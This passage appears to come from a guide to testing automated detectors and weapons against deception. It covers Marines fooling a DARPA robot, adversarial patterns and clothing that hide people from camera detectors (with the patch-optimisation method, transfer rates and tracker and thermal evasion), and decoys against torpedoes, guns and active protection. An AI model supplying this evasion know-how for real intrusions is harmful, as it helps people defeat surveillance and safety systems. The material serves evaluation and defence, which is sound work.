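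DARPA's reply to Business Insider partly supports the story. A spokesperson, who had not read the book, said the story appeared to refer to an early prototype test in Squad X Core Technologies, which was meant to help squads by detecting approaching people. The spokesperson did not confirm or dispute that the robot missed all eight Marines.

The reply also gives no date. Root joined DARPA in 2017, according to Federal Computer Week (2019), and moved to a senior post in another of its offices in June 2019, according to DARPA's *Dr. Phil Root*. The game probably took place between those dates. It was probably not part of the week in August 2018 when Marines tested Squad X equipment at Twentynine Palms in California, which Army Times' *DARPA program blending robots in the squad to find and destroy threats* (2018) describes. The game's six days of training and one day of play would also fill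 a week, but DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes the August test as the first of a related programme, Squad X Experimentation, and mentions no such game. Twentynine Palms is also in the Mojave Desert, where fir trees are hard to find.

The detector's design is just as unclear. In *Knock, knock. Who’s there?*, the journalist Adam Stone quotes Root on the ground robots of Squad X, but doesn't link the description to the robot in the traffic circle. The team trained the Squad X robots to recognise doors and windows so that they could spot people coming out, and the robots combined infrared scans, motion data and still pictures to judge whether someone was a threat. If the robot in the traffic circle worked this way, its failure was more serious than the press suggested, because a warm body tumbling down a road should produce both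 heat and motion signals. The emphasis on doors may also have left it badly prepared for people coming along the street. If it had only an ordinary camera, the result is less surprising.

It is also unclear whether the team started with a network that already recognised people. Developers often take a network trained on a large collection of photographs, which usually includes people sitting, bending or lying down, and adjust it with their own data. A detector trained only on six days of Marines walking would be easy to fool, and its failure would be weak evidence about detectors with broader training.

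DARPA's spokesperson told Business Insider that the detection ability shown in the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment." This may well be true, but the spokesperson didn't say what the expectations were, how many people approached or whether any of them tried to hide. A more crowded street, for example, would be harder for a detector but wouldn't test it against deception.

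DARPA's two accounts of its field experiments don't include a detection rate or describe anyone trying to fool the robots. In the 2018 account, robots found enemy positions and Marines fired on those positions before the enemy noticed. Root said that a squad could complete a mission that would normally take a platoon. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes robots that scouted ahead through desert and mock city blocks with radar and cameras, using a mixture of live and simulated equipment. The accounts are evidence that Marines found the equipment useful, but they don't show whether an enemy could sneak up on it.

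Press reports are also inconsistent about who organised the game. Business Insider wrote that the Marines devised it and put the robot in the circle, and PetaPixel wrote that they decided to test the system. But PetaPixel also quotes Root as saying, "I wanted to see, game on, what would happen." A passage from the book in *DARPA dweebs spent 6 days training a robot to detect humans*, an unsigned story that a user reposted on a forum, says that "they", apparently the DARPA team, "parked the robot" and that the Marines had to approach it. Most likely, DARPA set the rules and the Marines chose the tactics. The game was therefore a deliberate free-play test by the developers, at the early stage when Aragon and colleagues consider such tests most useful.

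Headlines about a "security camera" are also misleading, because the system was a prototype to support infantry, not a product for guarding buildings. Task & Purpose's report that the Marines worked out their approach in a day understates their familiarity with the robot. They had spent the previous six days walking around in front of it and had probably formed some idea of what it could recognise. The game is therefore better evidence about informed opponents than about a burglar who has never seen the sensor.

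Scharre cautioned in Task & Purpose that AI was advancing rapidly and that the test did not indicate what it could do in 2023. The test is probably at least seven years old now, and only tests on newer detectors can show whether they would do better. Scharre still thought that algorithms would always handle some unusual cases badly, and that a military opponent would have a reason to look for them.

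### Reading none out of eight

The binomial method from the previous section also works for failures. Suppose the detector has a fixed chance, d, of detecting a Marine who uses tactics like these. The chance that it misses all eight is (1 − d)⁸. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for d:

(1 − d)⁸ = 0.05, so d = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

A detector that caught more than 31% of such attempts would miss eight in a row less than 5% of the time. However, this calculation treats the eight Marines as eight independent attempts, and they probably weren't. The two in the box shared a single disguise and would have been caught together. The upper limit rises as the number of separate attempts falls:

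| How to count the attempts | Attempts | Upper limit on the detection rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each Marine separately | 8 | 31% |
| Each of the two pairs as one attempt | 6 | 39% |
| Only the three methods that Root describes | 3 | 63% |
| The whole game as one attempt | 1 | 95% |

The last row is cautious because all eight Marines faced the same robot on the same day. A loose cable or an alarm threshold set far too high would have made the robot miss all of them, regardless of the boxes or trees.

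Either the tactics worked or the detector wasn't functioning, because chance alone is not a believable explanation. If the detector had caught 90% of people whatever they did, the probability of eight independent misses would be 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million.

Even the 31% limit applies only to these tactics, with this detector, in the conditions of that day. The same robot may have detected 99% of the people who walked up to it normally. The Marines presumably chose methods they expected to work, so we can't average their results with those of ordinary walkers to get an overall detection rate. An intruder who crawled or carried a sheet of plywood might have done better or worse than the Marines.

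The game is also weak evidence of how often detectors fail in this way, because the episode would probably not have made it into a book if the robot had caught all eight Marines. But one Marine getting past undetected was enough to show that the detector had a weakness, provided it was working at the time.

A simple control could have shown whether the tricks caused the misses. Between attempts, one Marine could have walked up to the robot normally. If the robot had detected him every time, the disguises and somersaults would be the only reasonable explanation for the misses. The accounts mention no such check, although it would have taken only a few minutes. Measuring the detection rate for each trick would have taken much more work. Repeating the somersaults 29 times over the full distance would have meant covering nearly nine kilometres, so it would have made sense to let the Marines start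 closer to the robot.

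## Clothing, patterns and disguises against camera detectors

The Marines in the DARPA game improvised their disguises, but since 2019 researchers have also tried to hide people from camera detectors with printed patterns that a computer designs using the detector itself. These experiments are much better documented than the DARPA game, because the researchers film the disguise, run a detector on every frame and count the misses. In the best laboratory results, the detector misses the wearer in more than 90% of frames. The miss rate usually falls when the camera is further away, the cloth folds or the testers switch to another detector. Researchers also disagree about whether a real intruder would use a computed pattern when a cardboard box might work.

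### How researchers compute a pattern

Researchers compute an adversarial patch by adjusting a picture while keeping the trained network fixed. They paste a random pattern onto photographs of people and record a chosen detector's confidence that a person is present. A program then calculates the gradient, which is how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would raise or lower that confidence. The program changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the confidence, and repeats this many times.

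A pattern computed from a single photograph would probably fail on the next one, so the program works with many photographs and many simulated views. In simplified form, it looks for the pattern P that makes this sum as small as possible:

(1/M) Σᵢ Eₜ[ s(xᵢ, t(P)) ] + λV(P) + μN(P)

- xᵢ is one of M pictures of people, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all of them.
- t is a random change that imitates what happens to the pattern between the printer and the camera, such as rotation, blur or dimmer light. Eₜ is the average over many such changes.
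- s is the detector's highest confidence score for a person once the program has pasted the changed pattern onto the picture.
- V measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. Keeping it low gives a smoother pattern, since a camera would blur very fine detail.
- N measures how far the pattern's colours are from those that a printer can produce.
- λ and μ set how much V and N count compared with the detector's confidence.

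All these terms appear in Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé's *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues replaced N with a model of how printing alters colours.

The average in the formula can hide a view in which the pattern fails. Suppose a detector reports a person whenever its confidence reaches 0.5, and a pattern lowers the confidence to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in three views. The average is 0.4, which is below the threshold, but the detector still finds the person in the third view, and an intruder crossing a yard may pass through all three.

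The researchers then print the pattern, film someone wearing or holding it, and run the detector on the film. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of frames in which the detector misses the person. Xu and colleagues made this stricter by filming the wearer beside someone in ordinary clothes and counting a frame as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and found the other person. The accounts of the DARPA game don't mention such a control.

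### A held-up board and a T-shirt

Earlier researchers had hidden stop signs from detectors, which is easier because stop signs all look alike. Thys and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to try hiding people. They targeted YOLOv2, a popular detector that finds and labels objects in a single pass over the picture. They pasted their pattern onto photographs of pedestrians and counted how many people the detector still found.

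With the researchers' best pattern, YOLOv2 found 26% of the people it had detected in the untouched photographs. With a patch of random noise, it found 87%, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. Because the researchers used the detector's original findings as the correct answers, these percentages don't measure what share of all pedestrians it would find. One of the other patterns came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

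Thys and colleagues also printed a pattern on a board and filmed people holding it in front of their bodies. They judged that it worked quite well when held in the right place, but they didn't count the frames in which the detector missed the person.

Xu and colleagues printed patterns on T-shirts and filmed the wearers with a phone as they walked indoors and outdoors. They tested YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, a slower type of detector that first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies them. The detectors reported a person only when their confidence score was at least 70%.

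When the researchers added the pattern to existing video digitally, YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 74% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 61%. With the printed shirt, the rates fell to 57% and 47%. The pattern from Thys and colleagues, recomputed on the new training videos and printed on the same style of shirt, fooled YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames. A design that works on a flat board may therefore fail in most frames when printed on cloth.

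### Camouflage clothing in 2026

A patch on the chest doesn't work when the camera is behind the wearer. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a texture that covers whole shirts, skirts and dresses. More recent designs also cover the whole outfit and are meant to look like ordinary camouflage.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, assemble their camouflage in *AdvTiles* from small tiles, using a program to optimise both the tiles and their arrangement. They dressed a computer model of a person in the pattern and placed it in 912 street scenes, each in sun, rain, dusk and darkness. They kept 1,216 of the resulting 3,648 pictures for testing. YOLOv5, a later detector in the same family as YOLOv2, missed the person in 97.5% of the test pictures,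 compared with 12.8% for random camouflage and 12.6% for the 2019 patch.

Some older patterns did almost as well once the researchers repeated them over the whole outfit. The texture from Hu and colleagues, for example, reached 96.9%. The advance is therefore mostly that the new design performs this well while looking like natural camouflage. An earlier design with a similar look reached only 73.6%. Appearance matters if a guard is watching the screen or standing at the gate.

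Wang and colleagues also had real clothes made. They report success rates above 90% at most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The clothes did considerably better in physical tests than the 2019 T-shirt.

In these experiments, the detector sometimes missed the person but still reported something. In the simulated AdvTiles pictures, only about a quarter of the boxes YOLOv5 drew were correct detections of the person. Together with the detection rate, this implies roughly 75 wrong boxes per 1,000 pictures, compared with about 18 for the 2019 patch. If a wrong box is near the intruder, a guard who checks the alarm will still see him.

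The rule for counting a detector's box as correct can also change the result greatly. Researchers usually divide the area shared by the box and the person's true position by the total area the two cover, and often require a result of at least 0.5. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried several minimums on Faster R-CNN. The texture from Hu and colleagues had a success rate of 62% when a correct box needed an overlap of 0.5, but only 8% when 0.01 was enough. In most of the pictures that counted as successes at 0.5, the detector had apparently detected someone but drawn the box badly. That error is serious for a program that has to aim at a target, but it hardly matters for a perimeter alarm. The new VFACamou pattern had a success rate of about 93% under every minimum, which is much stronger evidence that it hides people.

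Yan and colleagues designed this clothing to hide soldiers from drones, with colours matched to the terrain. Their results depended heavily on the simulated views used in training. When they stopped varying the figure's size, the success rate against Faster R-CNN fell from 93% to 59%. They then printed the pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and filmed one person from a drone at changing distances and angles. They conclude from charts for five detectors that the clothing remains effective outdoors.

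Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. Yan and colleagues counted every missed frame as a success, even if the detector would have missed the same person in ordinary clothes. The simulated camera used in training was also never more than 18 degrees above the horizontal, so training did not cover the view from a drone hovering overhead, which would mostly show the wearer's head and shoulders.

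### Vehicles seen from above

In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested steeper views, using a car as the target. They were mainly concerned with self-driving vehicles, but their simulated camera views ranged from level with the car to directly overhead. They used 4,320 pictures for each pattern, covering all sides of the car, six kinds of weather and four distances from 5 to 20 metres.

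They report average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. In simulation, their pattern reduced YOLOv3's average precision from 0.53 to 0.02. For the physical test, they put printed stickers on a 1:24 scale model car and took about 1,200 photographs from 30 and 60 degrees above the horizontal. Average precision fell from 0.91 to 0.28. The two tests started from very different values, so it is fairer to compare the proportional drops, which were 96% in simulation and 69% on the model.

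The photographs were taken from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car, roughly the view from an upstairs window. A surveillance aircraft would be much further away, and the pattern might cover too few pixels to have any effect. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about steep viewing angles but little about hiding vehicles from aircraft.

Lou and colleagues also address the weakness of averaging by optimising more often on the views in which the pattern works worst. In simulation, this step lowered the average precision across six detectors from 0.097 to 0.068. An attacker who has to stay hidden along a whole route should care more about the worst views than about a small gain in the average.

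### Why results shrink outside the laboratory

Distance is probably the biggest obstacle for the wearer. The 2019 T-shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera, but beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer see the pattern clearly. In the AdvTiles simulations, the success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. Even the second figure is flattering, because the detector also missed more people in random camouflage as they moved away:

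| Simulated distance | AdvTiles | Random camouflage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79 points |
| 6 metres | 93.0% | 30.1% | 63 points |
| 9 metres | 60.8% | 32.2% | 29 points |

These distances don't apply directly to other cameras. Both teams used pictures of only 416 by 416 pixels. The pattern works only if the detector receives it in enough detail, so a sharper camera or a longer lens could help the wearer by capturing the pattern from further away. A tester should therefore record how many pixels the clothing covers, not just the distance in metres. Nine metres is still a short distance for a perimeter camera, which may have to watch a strip more than 100 metres long.

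The T-shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees from straight ahead, but much less well at 30. Full outfits largely solve this problem. In simulation, AdvTiles stayed above 95% from every side, though it fell from 98.8% to 88.9% as the camera rose from 5 to 30 degrees above the wearer.

Folds in the cloth and the wearer's arms can also distort or hide a pattern. Xu and colleagues included a model of how a shirt deforms as its wearer moves, which raised the printed shirt's success rate against YOLOv2 from 37% to 57%. Even with the model, the rate fell from 63% for someone running in place to 53% for someone crouching and 32% for someone sitting, who hid more of the pattern. A crawling intruder would hide most of a pattern on his chest, although many detectors already have difficulty detecting people who are crawling.

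Light changes the colours that reach the camera. The T-shirt's success rate against YOLOv2 was 64% indoors and 47% outdoors, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to changing light. The detector's average precision on the model car was 0.18 in normal light, 0.30 in strong light and 0.36 in low light, so the pattern worked best in normal light. Patterned clothing may therefore be less effective on a dark night, when an intruder can more easily avoid the guards.

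### When the attacker does not know the detector

Most of the figures so far come from white-box tests, in which the attacker has the network and can compute its gradient. In a black-box test, the attacker doesn't know the network's inner workings. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that such an attacker may still be able to submit pictures and see the answers. The black-box tests of clothing described here are usually harder for the attacker than that, because the researchers compute a pattern on one detector and try the finished pattern on another.

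In digital tests of the 2019 T-shirt, patterns computed on one of two detectors, YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN, fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. Xu and colleagues then computed a pattern against both at once, which fooled YOLOv2 in 53% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 47%. An attacker who can narrow the possibilities to a few detectors may therefore not need to know which one is in use, though the pattern is less effective than one made for that detector alone.

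The patterns of 2026 carry over better, but unevenly. An AdvTiles pattern computed on YOLOv8 fooled YOLOv5 in 76% of pictures and FCOS, a detector of a different design, in 97%. Yan and colleagues computed one pattern on Faster R-CNN and another on YOLOv8, and tried both on eight detectors in simulation:

| Detector tested | Pattern computed on Faster R-CNN | Pattern computed on YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
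| Faster R-CNN | 93% | 54% |
| Mask R-CNN | 96% | 79% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 58% |
| FCOS | 96% | 68% |
| SSD | 78% | 57% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 25% |
| YOLOv8 | 66% | 67% |
| YOLOv9 | 56% | 14% |

A detector's family name is a poor guide to whether a pattern computed on a related detector will fool it. The pattern computed on YOLOv8 did worst against YOLOv9, its closest relative by name. Among patterns computed on YOLOv8, a rival method from 2025 did better than Yan and colleagues' method on five of the eight detectors, which contradicts their claim that their method consistently outperforms all the others they tested.

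Larger models seem harder to fool. Lou and colleagues tested their car pattern on DINO and GLIP, which they call vision foundation models. In simulation, average precision fell from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP. They say this compromises "even the most advanced large-scale vision systems", which exaggerates the result, because both models still detected the cars fairly well. However, they computed the pattern on YOLOv3, so the test doesn't show how well DINO and GLIP would detect cars with a pattern made to fool them.

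Black-box figures better predict how well an attacker who knows nothing about the product will do. But many well-known detectors are free to download, and a manufacturer may have started from one of them. An attacker who guesses which one has much of what he needs for a white-box attack, unless later training changed the network so much that a pattern computed on the original no longer works. Buyers should therefore ask which network the product started from, and have testers compute a pattern on both that network and the finished product.

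### From missed frames to a missed intruder

A camera sees an intruder in many frames, so the success rate per frame doesn't show whether the alarm will sound. For example, a printed shirt might hide its wearer in 57% of frames. If a single detection raises the alarm, and assuming for simplicity that frames are independent, the chance that he avoids the alarm for ten frames is 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. If the system instead requires detections in at least five of the ten frames, his chance rises to about 56%. The manufacturer may have chosen the second rule to reduce nuisance alarms, but it makes the same shirt far more useful to an intruder.

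Detection results from neighbouring frames aren't independent. A shirt that hides its wearer from the detector in one frame will usually do so in the next, but may then fail for several seconds when the wearer turns. The only reliable way to measure how well the shirt works is to have people walk complete routes in it and count the alarms.

Many systems also use a tracker, software that links detections from successive frames into one person's path. A tracker can bridge a short gap in detections, so a shirt that hides its wearer only intermittently may achieve little. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reviews attacks on the tracker itself, which make it swap two people's identities or follow a person who isn't there. A person may gain more from being tracked as an authorised worker than from going undetected for a second.

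Adding a thermal camera to an ordinary one makes evasion harder, because printed colours have little effect on a thermal image. A person hidden in the colour image may still appear as a bright figure in the thermal one. Researchers have therefore tried to fool thermal detectors with small heated bulbs, stickers and special clothing. An attacker has to alter the colours and the heat pattern at the same time to beat both cameras.

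According to Dela Cruz and colleagues, in 2023 researchers demonstrated a single patch that works against both kinds of camera, and by 2026 they had made clothing that does so only when the wearer activates it with heat. Such clothing could look harmless at a checkpoint and be activated later at a fence. A system that reliably detects the wearer in tests with the clothing inactive may miss him once he activates it. The review doesn't compare success rates, so it doesn't show how reliably anyone can evade both cameras.

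As with other pairs of sensors, the second camera doesn't make evasion harder if the alarm sounds only when both cameras detect something. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the two pictures as a warning sign in itself.

Tests can be arranged in five stages: digital pictures, printed patterns at short range, changes of distance and camera, tracking over many frames, and combined sensors. Most studies cover the early stages, and far fewer cover all five. AdvTiles and VFACamou both measure success frame by frame with ordinary cameras, so even their outdoor results don't cover tracking or combined sensors.

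### Would a real opponent compute a pattern?

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that much of this research addresses a real threat. Their best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers had computed stickers that make a car's detector misread the sign, but a vandal could knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Similarly, someone who has to get past both a face recognition camera and a guard would prefer a good mask to patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

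Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised research on defences against changes too small for a person to notice, though. They could not find a convincing case in which an attacker needed his changes to be that small. Adversarial clothing doesn't depend on this assumption, since anyone can see the pattern. It is closer to a case they find plausible, in which the attacker may wear any disguise that guards won't find suspicious. Their question about easier methods still applies, and the Marines' cardboard box is a good example of one.

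A later article by Apruzzese and colleagues, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", states the objection in its title. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify a single attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that guards computer networks, and adds that outsiders normally can't see such a system's gradients or submit queries to it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines publicly reported attacks and finds that some of the supposedly real attacks were carried out by academics without malice. It is unclear who would want to repeat those attacks maliciously.

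The lack of known cases is evidence, but weaker evidence for cameras than for stop signs. A driver notices a missing sign, while an intruder whose shirt fools the detector sets off no alarm. Investigators who later find him on the recording may blame poor light or a bad camera. An army that had such clothing would also have good reason to keep it secret.

The main reply to the objection is that only one person has to compute the pattern, and everyone else can copy the print and wear it. The best support for this is the 2019 T-shirt, which fooled YOLOv2 in 59% of frames with people and places that had not appeared in the training videos. Some research teams, including Thys and colleagues, have also published their code, which reduces the work for the first person too.

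But a copied shirt may not work against a detector other than the one its pattern was computed for, and the buyer can't easily tell which detector a camera uses. Defenders can also get hold of a popular pattern. Gilmer and colleagues point out that defenders have a significant advantage when the attacker must commit to a method first, because they can collect examples and train a new model on them. A later section covers such repairs. The attacker can respond with a new pattern, but someone has to compute it.

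The objection is more convincing for burglars, who rarely know which detector they face and have cheaper options, than for armies, which can employ engineers, capture equipment and issue the same uniform to thousands of soldiers. The Chinese Academy of Military Science's involvement in AdvTiles and DARPA's funding of defences through its GARD programme show that military researchers take the idea seriously, but not that any army has used such clothing in the field. Armies, too, often choose simpler methods, such as laying tyres on parked bombers.

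A test team with little time should therefore start with boxes, blankets and odd ways of moving, which cost almost nothing and need no access to the network. If the likely opponent is an army, the team should also test printed clothing and have someone in ordinary clothes walk the same route as a control.

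## False targets for automated weapons

Decoys, unlike disguises, are meant to be noticed. A decoy that fools a fence sensor usually just sends a guard on an unnecessary check, but one that fools an automated weapon may make it waste a missile, hit a friendly ship or still be engaging the decoy when the real attack arrives. Testers therefore need to find out which features make the weapon treat something as a target, what attacking a false target wastes or damages, and what the weapon can't do in the meantime.

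A decoy has to copy only the features that the weapon measures. The Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, a small American jet-powered drone, can appear on radar as almost any type of aircraft. Its design is secret, but BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* explains the method from a related Boeing patent. The decoy picks up each radar pulse and returns it with several different delays, which makes the drone seem as long as a full-sized aircraft. It also adds the flicker that spinning engine blades give to an echo, and varies the signal so the point of reflection seems to wander, as it does on a large aircraft. A radar that checks only these features could not distinguish the decoy from a real aircraft, though a camera at close range would expose it immediately.

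### The German acoustic torpedo

In September 1943, German submarines began using a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's US Navy report *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (1946), describes how the Allies developed a decoy before they had seen the torpedo.

A gyroscope first kept the torpedo on a straight course towards the ship's expected position. Underwater microphones in the nose fed two channels, one more sensitive to sounds from the left and the other to sounds from the right. When one channel was louder by a certain margin, the rudder turned the torpedo to that side. The torpedo would steer towards any loud noise at the right pitch, whether or not it came from a ship. According to the naval weapons site NavWeaps, its designers tuned it to the propellers of escort ships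 travelling at 10 to 18 knots. Slowing from 15 knots to 7 cut the torpedo's homing range to about a fifth, but made the ship an easier target for ordinary torpedoes.

The Allied decoy was a pair of parallel steel bars or pipes that a ship towed about 180 metres behind it. Water rushing between them knocked them together, which made far more noise than the ship. The chapter includes a numerical example of how two sounds combine, in decibels, a scale on which an increase of ten means ten times the power. Suppose the quieter sound is the ship, which registers −12 in the left channel and 2 in the right. The decoy is ten decibels louder at the source and lies on the other side, so it registers 8 in the left channel and −3 in the right. Adding the powers gives:

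Left: 10 log₁₀(10⁻¹·² + 10⁰·⁸) ≈ 8.0

Right: 10 log₁₀(10⁰·² + 10⁻⁰·³) ≈ 3.2

The left channel is about 5 decibels louder. The analysts assumed that a difference of 3 decibels would move the rudder, so the torpedo would turn left towards the decoy. Without the decoy, the ship would have made it turn right.

Even a loud towed decoy could fail in two ways. A torpedo fired from almost straight ahead would hit the ship on its way to the decoy. A torpedo that passed over the decoy from behind would then have the ship in front of it and the decoy behind it, where the torpedo was least sensitive to sound. The British therefore towed two decoys side by side, so that one would still be beside the torpedo after it had passed the other. The Americans towed only one, because two were hard to handle and most of the evidence suggested that one was enough.

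Whether one decoy was enough depended on how sensitive the torpedo was to sound from behind. Engineers rebuilt the nose of an earlier model from a prisoner's description and found that its sensitivity to the rear was at most 28 decibels below its peak. Then, in June 1944, the US Navy captured a submarine carrying two of the newer torpedoes, known as T-5s. Their sensitivity to the rear was 42 decibels below its peak, so one decoy might not be enough after all.

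That October, the Navy observed 20 runs with captured torpedoes. The decoys gave good protection, except on one run when an older model made an erratic noise. One torpedo fired from 11 degrees off the bow hit the ship, but three fired from about 20 degrees missed by at least 30 metres. The Navy also ran three torpedoes at a ship without a decoy. These torpedoes followed the ship with little weaving, whereas those chasing a decoy swung widely from side to side and never passed directly over it.

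The analysts learned only after the war why the decoy had worked better than the theory predicted. The sharp clatter of the pipes disrupted the torpedo's electronics in a way nobody had anticipated. At close range, the rudder needed a difference of more than 12 decibels between the channels, which the microphones could not produce, so the torpedo kept turning until the decoy was well off to one side. If the electronics had reacted differently, the decoy could have done worse than predicted, so it was worth testing against the real weapon. Even 20 flawless runs would have shown only that the success rate was at least 86%, at 95% confidence. The Navy also never ran the version with a flat nose.

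Combat records are harder to interpret. By the end of the war in Europe, the Allies had counted 51 probable hits by T-5s, including 32 on antisubmarine ships. Seven of those ships were towing a decoy, three were moving slowly, and 22 probably had no countermeasure. The lower number of hits on ships with decoys doesn't show that the decoys worked, because nobody knew how many torpedoes had missed each group. If the Germans had fired 200 at ships with decoys and 100 at unprotected ships, the hit rates would be 3.5% and 22%. If they had fired 50 and 250, the rates would be 14% and 9%, and the decoys would seem to have made hits more likely.

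NavWeaps says the Germans used about 640 of these torpedoes, so roughly 8% hit something. The rest include duds, ordinary misses and torpedoes that chased a decoy. The analysts had also heard of an order not to fire at a ship near a decoy unless the submarine was almost directly behind it. If captains obeyed, the decoy prevented attacks that don't appear in any count of misses.

Towing the decoy protected the ship but made it less manoeuvrable, interfered with its sonar and warned the submarine that the ship was approaching. The Germans developed a successor torpedo that was less sensitive to the decoy's noise.

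### The Phalanx gun on USS Jarrett

On 25 February 1991, the American battleship USS Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait when the Iraqis fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles. Missouri released chaff, a cloud of small reflective strips that gives radar a false target. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away. Its Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for shooting down missiles at short range, was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. Some of the rounds hit Missouri.

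The damage was slight, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship. All but one bounced off, and the other went through a guest cabin without hurting anyone.

Accounts of the missiles differ. A Navy history published by the U.S. Department of Defense mentions two, one that fell between the ships and one that the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* adds that Missouri's flares and chaff confused the missile's guidance before Gloucester destroyed it. If so, the chaff fooled both an enemy missile and a friendly gun.

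The reason the gun fired is less clear. The Department of Defense writes that the gun "malfunctioned" and offers no explanation beyond "for some reason". Chaff soon slows down and drifts with the wind, so a gun that also checks a target's speed and course should normally ignore it. Missouri's own four Phalanxes were also in automatic mode and did not fire, as TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports. Jarrett's gun may have had a fault, or the chaff may have looked more like a missile from Jarrett's position.

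An initial report that a weapon malfunctioned can be wrong. After a Japanese warship shot down an American aircraft with a Phalanx in 1996, the first explanation was mechanical failure, but investigators later found human error, according to TWZ's *The Last Time a Japanese Warship Shot Down a U.S. Navy Plane*. The Navy has since added cameras that help crews tell friend from foe, according to the same article.

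Whichever explanation is right, the accident shows that a false target can cause harm even when nobody meant to deceive the weapon that fires at it. Missouri released its chaff for good reasons, but an opponent who understood the gun might have provoked a similar burst on purpose. Tests of an automatic gun should therefore include decoys released by its own side and record what lies behind the false target, since the rounds may hit it.

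### The RPG-30 and the time between two shots

Some armoured vehicles carry an active protection system, which automatically detects, tracks and responds to incoming rockets and missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*. The Russian RPG-30, a shoulder-fired rocket launcher, is designed to defeat these systems. A thin tube fires a 42-millimetre decoy, which is probably inert according to The Armourer's Bench's *RPG-30*, and the main tube fires a 105-millimetre armour-piercing rocket just behind it.

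The decoy is a real rocket flying at the tank, so the protection system makes no mistake about its speed or direction. It mistakes only the danger. While the system is dealing with the decoy, it can't stop the rocket that follows. The trick works if

g < r

where g is the time between the two arrivals and r is the time the system needs before it can engage again. Gizmodo's *Russia's New Armor-Fooling Rocket Grenade Is An "Abrams Killer" Apparently* puts g at about a tenth of a second. Army Guide puts r at 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, and The Armourer's Bench at perhaps half a second. With any of these figures, the main rocket arrives before the system has recovered.

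All of these numbers are suspect. StrategyPage (2008) wrote that the decoy leaves "a few seconds" ahead, which would give a system that recovers in half a second plenty of time. The Armourer's Bench says the gap is a matter of milliseconds, which fits the weapon's purpose much better. According to Federal News Network's *The answer before the question* (2008), early reports that the weapon had already countered American protection relied on an article by ITAR-TASS, a Russian state news agency, whose account of a new Russian weapon is much weaker evidence than a trial.

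StrategyPage also argued that the trick would not work against the newest systems, built to deal with several rockets at once, though it accepted that the decoy would still make them easier to overwhelm. Recovery time therefore depends on the protection system, not the rocket, and a figure for one model is a poor guide to another.

The RPG-30 entered service in 2012, and The Armourer's Bench reports that soldiers have used it extensively in Ukraine. This shows that the launcher itself works. To judge whether the decoy helps, one would need to know how often the RPG-30 hit vehicles whose protection was switched on, and how often a single rocket without a decoy hit such vehicles.

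Testers can measure the weakness without an RPG-30. They can fire pairs of inert rounds at a protection system, shortening the gap between them until the second round starts to get through. They should repeat this from different directions, because a launcher on the other side of the turret may be ready when the first is not. A system that ignores small rounds would not fire at the decoy, but testers would then have to check that it still intercepts small rounds that are dangerous.

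### Dummy guns and launchers in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use large numbers of imitation weapons. In *Война муляжей и мистификаций* ("The war of dummies and hoaxes"), the journalist Peter Suciu describes plywood copies of the M777, a howitzer that Russian forces are particularly keen to destroy. Volunteers supplied the copies, and more than 160 were at the front in 2025. Ukraine had received about 150 real ones, so even if all of those had survived and were in position, more than half of the apparent M777s at the front would have been dummies.

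Soldiers put tyre tracks, ammunition boxes and portable toilets around the dummies. These details matter because an experienced observer looks for signs of a gun crew as well as a gun. The dummies reportedly fooled some visiting Ukrainian officers.

A Ukrainian representative said that Lancets, Russian attack drones that cost about $35,000 each, had struck one dummy more than ten times. If so, the Russians used over $350,000 worth of drones on a plywood dummy that soldiers can repair and put back. Repairing the dummy also makes the previous attack look like a miss, so the Russians may attack it again. The claim is plausible, but it covers only one successful dummy, not those that the Russians ignored.

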